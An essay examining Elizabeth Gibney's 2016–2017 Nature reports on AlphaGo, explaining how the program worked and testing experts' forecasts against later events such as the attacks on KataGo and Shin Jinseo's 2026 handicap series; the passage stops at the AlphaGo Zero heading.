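# Elizabeth Gibney's reports in Nature on AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, 2016 to 2017

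## The five reports and the background a reader needs

AlphaGo is a family of computer programs that play the board game Go, built by DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence (AI) company that Google acquired in 2014. In October 2015 one of them beat Fan Hui, the European champion, and became the first program to defeat a professional on a full-sized board without a head start. Two years later DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a stronger program that had learned without any human games. Elizabeth Gibney covered these developments for the journal *Nature* in five news reports from January 2016 to October 2017. During that time, Go players and computer scientists made predictions about the next match and about what the same methods would do outside games, and later events have tested many of them.

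### Gibney, *Nature* and the five reports

Gibney mainly covered physics. She joined *Nature* in 2013 as a physical sciences reporter, according to *Elizabeth Gibney*, a 2018 speaker biography from the ScienceWriters meeting. She had previously reported on universities and research policy, and spent two years as a staff writer at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Her author page at Scientific American, up to 2026, also lists mostly physics articles, on nuclear clocks, time crystals and the Large Hadron Collider, with an occasional piece on AI.

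*Nature* was closer to AlphaGo than most news outlets, because the journal also published DeepMind's two scientific papers on Go. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, by Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), described AlphaGo, and *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) described AlphaGo Zero. Gibney's reports of January 2016 and October 2017 came out in the same weeks as the papers. The journal had also known about the Fan Hui match for some time. DeepMind held the match behind closed doors, and Toby Manning recalls in *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* that the referee had to sign a non-disclosure agreement before learning what the job was. A *Nature* editor, Tanguy Chouard, was one of the few spectators, according to the introduction to Chouard (2016), *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion*. The news desk therefore had unusually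 good access, and it was also covering a paper that its own journal had chosen to print.

| Date | Title in *Nature* | What is open to read |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2016 | Google AI algorithm masters ancient game of Go | Catalogue record with a one-line summary |
| 27 January 2016 | Go players react to computer defeat | Full text, in a reprint |
| March 2016 | What Google's winning Go algorithm will do next | Catalogue record without a summary |
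| 4 January 2017 | Google reveals secret test of AI bot to beat top Go players | Full text, in a reprint |
| 18 October 2017 | Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go | Title and date |

Two of the five reports are open to read in full, and the other three are known here only from their catalogue records. Scientific American reprinted the two open reports with permission. The one on players' reactions in January 2016 appeared there as *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, and the one on the secret test as *Secret Test of Google AI Bot Stops Top Go Players*. The magazine belonged to *Nature*'s publisher, as it disclosed in its own story on the Fan Hui match, *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*. The catalogue summary of *Nature*'s main story of January 2016, *Google AI algorithm masters ancient game of Go*, is one sentence: "Deep-learning software defeats human professional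 for first time." The record for Gibney's *What Google's winning Go algorithm will do next* (2016) lists it as news in the 17 March issue and has no abstract.

The reprint of the secret-test story wrongly gives 4 January 2016 as the date of first publication. The year should be 2017, because the story refers to AlphaGo's victory over the South Korean champion Lee Sedol "last year", and that match took place in March 2016.

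### Go, and why it resisted computers

The rules of Go are short enough that Chris Maddison, one of AlphaGo's developers, covered them in four slides of his university lecture *AlphaGo and game-playing* (2021). The board is a grid of 19 by 19 lines that starts empty. Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection, with Black going first. Stones do not move once placed, but a player who surrounds a connected group of enemy stones removes it from the board. No move may recreate an earlier position, which stops the players from capturing and recapturing forever. The winner is whoever occupies or surrounds more intersections at the end. A much weaker player can take a handicap, meaning some free stones at the start.

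For decades, the standard way to write a strong game program was the method that had worked for chess, which *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) describes. The program lists every legal move, every reply, and every reply to the reply, as far ahead as the computer can manage. It then scores the positions at the ends of these branches and works back to the best move, skipping branches that obviously involve bad play. IBM's Deep Blue used a search of this kind to beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In Go, both the listing of moves and the scoring of positions fail.

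A computer cannot list every possible game because there are too many moves. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, told Scientific American that a player has on average about 20 possible moves per turn in chess and about 200 in Go. Looking four moves ahead would then mean considering 160,000 lines of play in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. The paper by Silver, Hassabis and colleagues gives somewhat different figures, with 35 possible moves per turn and about 80 moves per game for chess, and 250 and about 150 for Go. The number of possible games is roughly the number of moves per turn raised to the power of the number of moves per game, which gives a 124-digit number for chess and a 360-digit number for Go. No computer can search through all the possible games of chess either, so the number of games alone does not explain why a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997 while the best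 Go players remained unbeaten by computers for longer.

Chess programs could break off a search after a few moves because they could tell roughly who was ahead by adding up the pieces, counting a queen as worth more than a pawn and making some allowance for where the pieces stood. In Go all stones are alike, and a large group may be secure or already lost, depending on stones elsewhere on the board and on unfinished fights. Schaeffer and colleagues considered the difficulty of judging who is ahead a bigger problem than the number of moves. Masters rely on years of experience to do this, which is hard to write down as rules.

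There is an exact answer to the question of who is ahead, and it helps to see why it is out of reach. Let a finished game have the value +1 if Black has won and −1 if White has. Then work backwards: when Black is to move, a position is worth the highest value among the positions Black can reach, and when White is to move, the lowest. In symbols, with *s* for a position and *s′* for any position one move later:

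$$v^*(s) = \max_{s'} v^*(s') \text{ (Black to move)}, \qquad v^*(s) = \min_{s'} v^*(s') \text{ (White to move)}$$

Maddison gives a simple example in which Black has two moves. The first wins immediately. The second lets White choose between winning and losing, and since White will choose to win, that move is worth −1. Black therefore plays the first move, so the position is worth +1. Calculating values this way for Go would mean working back through about 10<sup>170</sup> legal positions.

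From about 2005, Go programmers did without the missing score by using Monte Carlo tree search, which samples many lines of play and spends more effort on the moves that look promising. In its simplest form, the program repeatedly finishes the game with random moves for both sides and counts the wins. In an example from Schaeffer and colleagues, random play wins 73 percent of the time after move A and 54 percent after move B, so A looks better. The estimate is crude. If both players in Maddison's toy case chose moves by coin flip, Black's position would come out at ½ instead of +1, though the winning move would still look better. Even so, the method lifted Go programs from weak play to the level of strong amateurs.

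### How a program can learn to play

DeepMind used neural networks so that its program could learn what a Go master knows from examples and practice, instead of having programmers write that knowledge down or do without it. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which change during training until its outputs are useful. For example, a network for reading handwritten digits takes in the brightness of every pixel in a picture. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, and the last layer produces ten scores, one for each digit. With random weights, the scores are worthless. After each batch of pictures, training shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the answers less wrong. For Go, Silver and colleagues treated the board as a picture of 19 by 19 points.

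Supervised learning trains a network to reproduce given answers. In Go the answers can be the moves of strong human players. Suppose that in some recorded position the human played in the upper left corner, and the network gave that move a probability of 10 percent. Training adjusts the weights so that the figure rises a little, then goes on to the next position. For a network with weights σ that gives move *a* in position *s* the probability *p*, the rule is:

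$$\Delta\sigma \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\sigma(a|s)}{\partial \sigma}$$

This means only that the weights move in the direction that makes the human's choice more likely. A network trained this way gets better at guessing what a good player would do, which is a different aim from winning. It cannot tell a master's good moves from the master's mistakes.

In reinforcement learning there are no given answers. The program tries things, and choices that lead to reward become more likely. Say a program rates two moves equally, picks the left one and goes on to win. The left move, along with everything else the program played in that game, becomes a bit more likely in future. Had it lost, those moves would have become less likely. Silver and colleagues used almost the same formula as before, with ρ for the weights and one extra factor, *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss:

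$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t|s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z_t$$

Here *a* is the move the program itself, not a human, played at turn *t*. A single game gives a poor signal, because a brilliant move counts as bad if a later blunder loses the game. Such errors cancel out only over a great many games.

In self-play, a form of reinforcement learning, a program learns from games against itself or an earlier version of itself. If a beginner program plays both sides at noughts and crosses, either side at first wins only by accident, when three marks happen to line up. Once the program has learned to line them up on purpose, its opponent has too, so it next has to learn to block. The opponent improves as fast as the learner, and the program needs no teacher. However, a program may learn to beat only its own current way of playing, so Silver and colleagues drew opponents at random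 from earlier versions.

Learning by self-play was an old idea by 2016. *Student of Games*, a paper on general game-playing algorithms, recounts that Arthur Samuel had a checkers program improving this way in the 1950s and that TD-Gammon later taught itself backgammon to master level. But no program had mastered Go this way.

### "Another 10 years or so"

Most accounts of the Fan Hui match mention that it came about ten years earlier than expected. According to DeepMind's announcement, Silver and Hassabis (2016), *AlphaGo*, experts had predicted that a computer would need at least another ten years to beat one of the elite professionals. Manning, the referee and treasurer of the British Go Association, told *Nature* that players had expected computers to reach professional level eventually, but that "it was going to take another 10 years or so" (quoted from Scientific American's reprint).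 His colleague Jon Diamond had expected a harder target, beating the very best players, to take at least five to ten years, according to the British Go Association's *AlphaGo Match against Fan Hui*, which also says that DeepMind was giving the association some sponsorship.

All of these statements date from after the match, when people were recalling their expectations and already knew the outcome. DeepMind also had some reason to like a long forecast, because it made the result more impressive. For "at least a decade away", Silver and colleagues cite a survey by Jonathan Schaeffer from 2000, one by Martin Müller from 2002, and a magazine article from 2014. A forecast of ten years or more from 2000 or 2002 would have been correct. Only the 2014 article can show that anyone still expected it to take another decade shortly before the match. There is good reason to think some people did. In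 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, guessed maybe ten years, though he added that he did not like to make predictions.

Schaeffer and Müller had returned to the subject with Akihiro Kishimoto in July 2014, and their article is probably the best guide to what specialists thought before anyone knew about AlphaGo. They reported that programs already matched the best humans on the 9-by-9 board used by beginners, where their own program, Fuego, had beaten the top professional Chou Chun-hsun in 2009. On the full board, Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional, but only with four free stones. Progress had been rapid after 2005 but slower in recent years. They were confident that programs would one day match the human masters, though they named no year, and they expected this to come from adding a little Go knowledge to random play.

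Ten years was a reasonable guess for anyone who extended that curve. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui fifteen months after the article appeared, using a neural network that DeepMind had trained to evaluate positions, a step that Schaeffer and colleagues had found it best to skip altogether.

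## January 2016: the defeat of Fan Hui and the predictions that followed

### How AlphaGo chose a move

The program that beat Fan Hui, later known as AlphaGo Fan, kept the Monte Carlo tree search of earlier Go programs and added neural networks to guide it. Silver and Hassabis explained in DeepMind's announcement that one network reduced the number of moves to consider at each turn, and another reduced the number of turns to look ahead. The chess method had failed in Go at both of these points.

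The policy network gives each legal move a probability of being worth playing. DeepMind trained it by supervised learning on 30 million moves from human experts' games, until it predicted the human's move 57 percent of the time, compared with a previous best of 44 percent. A program that can predict an expert's move doesn't have to spend much time on the roughly 200 other moves.

DeepMind then improved the policy network by having it play thousands of games against itself. The improved network could beat the best existing Go programs without looking ahead, even though those programs built enormous search trees.

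DeepMind also used the self-play games to train the value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. This estimate was the Go equivalent of counting the pieces in chess, and it let the program stop exploring a line of play after a few moves and still have an idea of who was ahead.

The search brings the networks together. Starting from the position on the board, AlphaGo follows one line of play, picking moves for both sides, until it comes to a position it has not yet examined. It judges that position with the value network and by quickly playing the game out to the end. The result goes into the running average of every move along the line, and the program starts again from the top. At each step along the way it picks the move with the highest score:

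$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

*Q* is the average result so far of the lines that went through this move, here on a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. *P* is the probability that the policy network gives the move. *n* is the number of times the search has tried this move, and *N* is the total number of tries for all the moves in this position. The programmers set the constant *c*, and a higher value makes the program explore more.

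Suppose that *c* is 1 and that the search has tried two moves 63 times between them:

| Move | *Q* | *P* | *n* | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.40 | 60 | 0.40 × 7.94 / 61 = 0.05 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.10 × 7.94 / 4 = 0.20 | 0.68 |

Move A has the better results and the policy network rates it higher, but the program explores B next because three tries are too few to dismiss it. The second term shrinks each time the search tries B. If B's average stayed at 0.48, the program would try it five times in a row and then go back to A. If one of those tries turned up a strong continuation, B's average would rise and the search would stay with it for longer. The program can therefore drop a weak move after a handful of tries and still find a good move that the policy network has underrated.

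After searching, AlphaGo plays the move that did best. Because it concentrated on so few moves, it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue did against Kasparov.

### Five games in London

DeepMind first tested AlphaGo against other programs. Running on a single machine, it won all but one of 500 games against the strongest of them, and it still won most games when it gave them four free moves at the start. A version that ran on many machines was even stronger. DeepMind then invited Fan Hui, who had won the European championship three times, to its London office, where AlphaGo beat him in all five games between 5 and 9 October 2015.

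Fan was a 2-dan professional, on a scale that goes up to 9, so the result left open how the program would do against the best players. DeepMind's next opponent was Lee Sedol, whom Silver and Hassabis described as the top player of the past decade. Lee said he was confident of winning.

### Six comments and a bet on Lee Sedol

Gibney's second report of 27 January 2016, which covers players' reactions and was reprinted in Scientific American, consists of six comments on the match. Two are from Hassabis and David Silver of DeepMind, who had built the program and had a reputation to protect. Silver had led much of the work on AlphaGo. The other four are from Fan, the referee Toby Manning, Hajin Lee of the International Go Federation, and the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program Chinook had solved draughts in 2007.

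Schaeffer made the most specific forecast of any outsider. He said the defeat of Fan Hui was not yet a "Deep Blue moment", because AlphaGo still had to beat a truly top player, and he would bet on the human in the March match. He compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy that had become very good very quickly but lacked experience, which had mattered a lot in chess and draughts. Deep Blue had started beating grandmasters regularly in 1989 and needed another eight years to beat the world champion. Still, Schaeffer thought AlphaGo could reach that point within a year or two, with some improvements and more computing power.

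AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, five months after the Fan match. Schaeffer lost the bet, though the longer forecast came true well before its deadline. The argument about experience was probably a poor guide to a program that could play thousands of games against itself between matches, though it was reasonable for one whose skill depended on its programmers.

Hajin Lee gave each side a 50 percent chance. She had first thought that the challengers had no idea how strong the top player was, but changed her mind after hearing more about AlphaGo. A single match cannot prove even odds wrong, since AlphaGo would have won at least four games out of five about 19 percent of the time even if every game had been a coin toss. Her forecast looks better than the players' confidence. Fan had expected to beat AlphaGo, Manning had expected the same, and Lee Sedol, she reported, doubted that the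 computer was his equal.

Silver made no forecast, saying only that the team would be very disappointed to lose. Hassabis hoped that AlphaGo would eventually surpass the best humans, and looked forward to seeing what new things it would invent. The first hope came true within weeks. The usual evidence for the second is the program's 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol. Hassabis called this unconventional play the "most incredible moment" of the match and a sign that AI can be creative, The Korea Times (2026) reported from Seoul. But he was judging his own prediction, and stronger evidence is that professionals, who have no stake in DeepMind's reputation, have since adopted many moves from Go programs.

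Three of the six also remarked on how human the program seemed. Fan said that if no one had told him, he might have taken it for a slightly strange but very strong person. Manning replayed the games and could not tell which side was the computer, except that AlphaGo used less time and preferred calm moves to starting a fight. Hassabis called its style quite human-like. One would expect this from a network that had begun by imitating 30 million human moves. The resemblance is weak evidence of how such a program behaves in positions that rarely come up in games between people.

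### How solid was the wall?

Fan told Gibney that AlphaGo was "very strong and stable, it seems like a wall". He thought that people make very big mistakes when they are tired or want too badly to win, and that the program did not. Manning compared AlphaGo with older Go software, which would play many sensible moves and then suddenly start playing badly. He had seen no sign of this in AlphaGo.

The best test of the wall so far used a different program, KataGo, which anyone can download and run. It has a policy network, a value network and a tree search with a selection rule like AlphaGo's, but it learned by self-play without human games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weak versions, rather than against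 itself. It used KataGo's own network to predict the replies to its moves.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues forbade such passes and repeated the training. The second adversary exploits a more serious weakness. It lets KataGo form a ring of connected stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not try to save the ring until it is one move from capture, and loses a large part of the board at once.

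This "cyclic" attack won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo when KataGo used enough search to be superhuman. More search helped KataGo only somewhat, and the adversary still won 72 percent of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Yet amateurs easily beat the adversary. Human experts can learn the attack and use it without a computer, and it also works against other strong Go programs.

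KataGo's developer responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. The patched program coped well with the original adversary, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new adversaries that beat it. One won 91 percent of games against the strongest KataGo network of December 2023, at a moderate level of search, by getting KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. Another used the ring again, in a larger and more oblong form, and won 56 percent of games against the network of May 2024, even at a high level of search.

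They also tried two defences of their own. In the first, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power, won 81 percent of games at a moderate level of search. In the second, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a different design for processing images, in case the old design was causing the weakness, but the cyclic attack still worked.

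Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play can leave a program's misjudgments undetected. The program may never meet the positions it misjudges if its only opponent has the same strength and habits. If they are right, Silver's caution in January 2016 was the most far-sighted of the six comments. He told Gibney that humans have "a lot of tricks up their sleeve" that the team could not train against.

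None of this shows that AlphaGo Fan had the same weakness, because nobody in these studies attacked it, and it had learned partly from human games. The closest case is an attack by Timbers and colleagues on a replica of AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned by self-play. According to Wang and colleagues, that attack won 65 percent of games when the replica searched 800 positions per move. Fan's wall is a good description of playing a strong Go program in the normal way. Such programs don't tire or get nervous, but some of them make serious mistakes in positions that a beginner could be taught to defend.

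### Shin Jinseo against KataGo, July 2026

Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, won two of three games against KataGo in Seoul ten years after AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. He had a two-stone handicap in every game, and human experts had already beaten KataGo with the cyclic attack. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* presented the result as the first human defeat of KataGo and an encouraging sign of what people can do, and its headline does not mention the handicap.

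Shin had chosen the two-stone handicap himself. He said before the series that it was impossible to beat today's AI on even terms, and that three stones would probably have made him the favourite, according to a Korean preview by 이 (2026), *“2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결*. According to the same preview, Shin had five hours per game, followed by a single overtime period of 30 seconds, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. The organisers also made KataGo stop calculating while Shin thought, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report.

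The same newspaper put the value of the two stones at about 17 points. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a report from a Chinese news site, gave Shin a lead of 18.5 points and a 99 percent chance of winning at the start of the last game. That percentage presumably assumes that both sides play at the program's level, and Shin had lost the first game badly with the same head start.

Shin won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. He started each with a lead of 18.5 points, so he gave back about 14 points in one game and 7 in the other. This suggests that KataGo played better than Shin even in the games it lost, though the measure is rough because a player who is ahead will often give up a few points to keep the position safe.

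Shin won by protecting his lead. In the second game he chose an opening that settled much of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up, and in the third he avoided big fights and built territory. 羊城晚报 explained that when a program starts a fight or leaves a weak group alone, it has almost certainly worked out an answer already. This is close to what Fan had said about the wall.

The result was still impressive. Most people in the Go world had expected Shin to lose the series and would have counted one win as a success, and KataGo had an overwhelming record against professionals at two stones, as 观察者网 noted from Korean press reports. The series gives an idea of how large the gap is, since the best human player can compete with KataGo when given two stones and much more time. It doesn't show whether Shin could have beaten AlphaGo. According to 이, someone proposed that match when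 Hassabis visited South Korea in April 2026, but Google opposed it.

### What players did with the software

Manning's forecast about training has held up best of all the outside comments. He expected Go players to use the software to find their mistakes, as chess players had done after Deep Blue. Korean professionals now use KataGo more than any other program in training, and Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* describes daily practice with such programs as normal. Lee Sedol said in a piece for Google's blog, Lee (2024), *8 years later*, that students can learn far more from games played by AI.

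Manning was thinking of players who check their own games for mistakes. He did not foresee that many professionals would also memorise and copy the moves the program recommends, as they now do. Shin's moves match the program's first choice more than 37 percent of the time, according to Digital Watch, which also reports a debate about whether copying the program has made the game less creative. The percentage is hard to interpret because a position often has several good moves, so a player who departs from the program's first choice has not necessarily made a mistake.

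It is also unclear how much better the training has made people. 장 (2026), *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*, reports a conversation in September 2026 in which Lee Sedol called the difference between himself and Shin one of "heaven and earth". Lee is a retired champion being generous to his successor, and Shin might have been the stronger player without any computer. Shin had not expected AI to help his generation catch up with it. At 18, after losing to the South Korean program HanDol in January 2019, he told Aju News that professionals of his age would find it difficult to win even if they worked hard. He still thought so in 2026 about even games.

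Some players think that the software has made Go worse as a pastime. In a discussion of *how go players disempower themselves to ai* on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that programs are poor partners for games and reviews because they are so strong, and that they cannot talk about a game the way another player can. People at the participant's school used them anyway, and lost some of the conversation they used to have when reviewing games together. Hajin Lee had told Gibney in January 2016 that a stronger computer would not diminish the game. Lee Sedol recalls that Go became more popular in South Korea after his match.

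## March 2016 to January 2017: Lee Sedol, Master and the question of what came next

### Five games in Seoul

AlphaGo and Lee Sedol played five even games in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016, with two hours per player and a $1 million prize. AlphaGo won the first three games, which decided the match, then lost the fourth and won the fifth. Google wrote afterwards that the 4–1 result had surprised everyone, including the company.

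Two moves from the match became famous: AlphaGo's 37th in game two and Lee's 78th in game four. Move 37 looked like a mistake to professional commentators, but about a hundred moves later the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place for AlphaGo, as Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond*. In game four, AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half but answered move 78 with a mistake, according to the match diary by Hassabis (2016), *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*. It then played a string of bad moves and resigned after move 180.

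Google put the chance that anyone would play move 37 at 1 in 10,000, and gave the same figure for move 78. The figure presumably comes from a policy network, which, if so, may explain the collapse. In the formula that guides AlphaGo's search, with the constant *c* set to 1, an untried move with a probability of 0.0001 gets an exploration bonus of only 0.03, even after the program has tried the other moves 100,000 times in total. The program may therefore spend almost no time on such a move, and an opponent who finds it reaches positions that the program has hardly examined. The two moves suggest that the search could still choose a move to which the network gave a very low probability, as with move 37, but could also miss one, as with move 78.

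In game four against Lee, AlphaGo suddenly started playing badly. This also weakens Toby Manning's impression from the Fan Hui games that AlphaGo, unlike older Go programs, did not do this.

### The debate about uses beyond games

In her report of 17 March, Gibney asked what DeepMind would do next. In the catalogue summary, she presents AlphaGo's techniques as potentially useful in many areas but hard to apply beyond games. The medical index PubMed files the report under diagnosis, language and smartphones, so she probably mentioned medicine and conversation.

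Other outlets asked researchers the same question in early 2016. In Scientific American's story on the Fan Hui match, Hassabis hoped the methods would one day help model the climate and analyse complex diseases. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, suggested computerised dialogue. Jonathan Schaeffer thought such programs might eventually find answers to social problems that people can express as games, such as national politics or international climate negotiations.

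The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected more reactions in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016). Francesca Rossi of IBM thought the techniques seemed general enough for situations other than games. Bart Selman, another AI researcher, considered AlphaGo a bigger advance in AI than Deep Blue because it combined deep learning with search. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, called the combination of methods very powerful "for Go", but could not yet say whether the result mattered as much as Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov.

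The AI researcher Gary Marcus wrote that the real question was whether the technology could work outside games. Gleiser (2016) quotes this in *Is the Fear of Intelligent Machines Justified?* and adds, as a reason for doubt, that the rules of real life are often not rigid and people keep doing unexpected things. Google was also cautious, writing in a post after the match that a machine able to learn the full range of human intellectual tasks was still a long way off.

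The computer scientist Michael Nielsen made the most careful argument of the time in *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?*, a column for Quanta Magazine that March. He saw AlphaGo as the leading edge of a trend towards programs that capture intuition. Deep Blue, he explained, had judged chess positions by more than 8,000 factors, and this knowledge was of little use outside chess. AlphaGo had learned to judge positions from examples and practice, and other neural networks had learned 49 Atari video games and the styles of painters in broadly similar ways.

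But "intuition" covers many abilities, and Nielsen warned that success with one did not guarantee success with the others. Researchers could fool a very good image-recognition network with changes too small for a person to notice, and a similar weakness was later found in KataGo. AlphaGo had also needed 150,000 human games to learn, far more than a person does.

Much of the disagreement comes from using "general" to describe both training methods and the programs they produce. A method can be general even if each program it produces does only one thing. AlphaGo's networks could not play chess or diagnose a patient, but DeepMind could use similar methods to train another network for another task. Rossi and Nielsen were mainly talking about the methods. Whether Marcus's doubts applied to those methods depended on whether other tasks offered what the methods needed.

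### Why games are easy to learn from

A program learning Go has three advantages that are rare outside games. The first is unlimited practice. AlphaGo played millions of games against itself after the match with Lee, and a lost game wasted only computing time. A program that learned medicine this way would have to give patients millions of bad treatments first. Hospital records show what happened to patients who received a certain drug, but not what would have happened to them with a different one.

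Go also has fixed rules, so AlphaGo can look ahead by computing exactly what the board will look like after each move. A doctor can only roughly predict a patient's condition a month after prescribing a drug. In conversation there is no list of legal replies, and the other person may change the subject.

Finally, every game of Go has a clear winner under the rules, which gives reinforcement learning the score it needs for each attempt. In medicine the result may take years, and doctors and patients may disagree about whether a longer life was worth the side effects. An ordinary conversation has no rule for deciding who won. Self-play doesn't help, because two programs that start without any English and train only by talking to each other have nothing to push them towards it.

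The Conversation's *Google’s Go triumph is a milestone for artificial intelligence research* made much the same distinction in early 2016. It said the real world was full of ill-defined questions, but predicted that the techniques would work in medicine, education or any other field with data and outcomes people could evaluate.

### How the debate looks in 2026

Bengio was right that computers would learn to hold a conversation, but they learned it mostly from human text. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes the basic training step, in which a language model predicts the missing last word of a passage. This is close to the first stage of AlphaGo's training, when the policy network predicted a human expert's next move. Developers then add reinforcement learning. Conversation, unlike Go, has no rule that decides who has won, so a common version uses human preferences instead. People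 compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that this network scores highly.

Nielsen had hoped that programs would learn to manage with fewer human examples, but chatbots succeeded with vastly more. Hassabis writes that Google's latest Gemini models use some techniques from AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero. He has an interest in tracing current products back to AlphaGo, but the claim is plausible, and it is consistent with most of the models' knowledge having come from text.

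Reinforcement learning has helped language models most where a computer can check the answer, as with a mathematics problem that has a known solution or a piece of software that must pass a set of tests. A computer can judge these as easily and clearly as the result of a Go game, unlike an essay or a piece of advice. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports some consensus that language models are bad at tasks that are hard to verify.

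The post also gives a reason not to draw the line too sharply. Its author had 12 models, released over three years, attempt to reproduce the same piece of research. Their attempts improved steadily, though pass-or-fail grading would have shown a sudden jump. The earliest models got so little right that an automatic check would have given them no marks, and people at the time might have concluded that such a task couldn't be verified. Tests of AI may also exaggerate the contrast. Standard benchmarks favour tasks that are precisely specified and automatically graded, as Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues note in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, so progress on other tasks is easier to overlook.

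Progress in medicine has been slower. MIT IDE's *Gary Marcus Probes AI's Limitations* (2017) reports that in November 2017 Marcus still saw a long way to go for automated diagnosis. Hassabis can now point to protein structure prediction, and to an AI "co-scientist" that arrived at a hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance which researchers at Imperial College London had spent years developing. These are real contributions to research on disease, though Hassabis calls DeepMind's scientific models highly specialised, and they come before clinical trials, the slowest step. *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (Neely, 2026) summarises an example from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in which AI speeds up drug discovery while trials still take years. Trials are slow because someone has to wait and see what happens to the patients, which is also one reason a program cannot learn medicine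 by self-play.

Narayanan and Kapoor, writing with Rishi Bommasani, argue from such cases that the speed of human and organisational change will generally limit the effects of AI more than its capabilities will (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*). Schaeffer's idea of turning climate negotiations into a game faces a related difficulty, because someone must first write down how much each government values each outcome, and governments have reasons to hide or dispute those numbers. Even a program that searched the game extremely well could therefore produce an agreement that no government would sign.

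Marcus asked the right question in 2016, and The Conversation came closest to answering it. The methods were later used outside games, and they have worked best where people had plenty of data and could tell a good result from a bad one.

### The mystery player

While researchers debated other uses, DeepMind kept improving AlphaGo's play. In late December 2016 an anonymous player called Master began beating top professionals on the online Go servers Tygem and FoxGo. By 4 January it had played more than 50 games and won all of them, except perhaps one that some reports counted as a tie because Chen Yaoye's connection had timed out. Master beat Ke Jie, the world number one, and Gu Li, who offered 100,000 yuan (about 14,400 dollars) to any human who could defeat it.

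Many players guessed that Master was a program, but some suspected a Chinese or South Korean team. On 4 January Hassabis revealed on Twitter that it was a new version of AlphaGo. In Gibney's report of that day, reprinted in Scientific American, Rémi Coulom, the developer of Crazy Stone, pointed out that online games are usually faster than tournament games, which favours the computer. He still expected Master's online results to correlate strongly with its performance in slow, serious games.

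The test came in May 2017, when AlphaGo played Ke Jie in Wuzhen, China. The choice of Ke also addressed a complaint about the Seoul match, since Gleiser had noted that one ranking put Lee Sedol only fifth in the world. AlphaGo won 3–0, as Robohub's *No more playing games* (2017) reported. It won the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin, but this doesn't mean that Ke came close to winning, because AlphaGo chose moves to maximise its chance of winning rather than its lead and would give up points to make a win safer. Three games are a small sample, and an equal opponent would lose all three one time in eight, but together with the online results they are strong evidence that Coulom was right.

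Niall Cardin, a British player, was more interested in what people could learn from the games. AlphaGo had played only about a dozen public games before Master appeared, and Cardin told Gibney that the new ones contained many "really new and surprising" moves. Ke Jie had evidently studied them. In the first game at Wuzhen, he placed an early stone on a 3–3 point, three lines in from both edges of a corner. Google's *AlphaGo’s next move* (2017) described this opening as highly unusual among human players and a favourite of AlphaGo's. It also announced that AlphaGo would play no more matches and that the team would turn to general algorithms that might help scientists find cures, save energy or invent new materials.

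### The missing subject of safety

Gibney's two open reports, on the reactions to Fan Hui's defeat and on Master, do not mention AI safety or how people might keep control of more capable programs, although these subjects were already being discussed publicly. The day after the Seoul match ended, Gleiser connected AlphaGo with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence. He also cited an open letter, signed by Hassabis and DeepMind's other founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, which called for research to ensure that AI systems "do what we want them to do". Gleiser thought that people did not need to worry for the foreseeable future while they looked for safeguards.

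Conn's article for the Future of Life Institute, which exists to reduce such risks, made the same omission. It discussed only how strong AlphaGo was and what else its methods might do. Both of Gibney's reports were short news stories about a program that could only place stones, pass or resign.

For about a week during the Master test, DeepMind had professionals play against an experimental program without telling them what it was. Gibney's report did not address the smaller question of whether DeepMind should have told them.

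## October 2017: AlphaGo Zero and learning without human games

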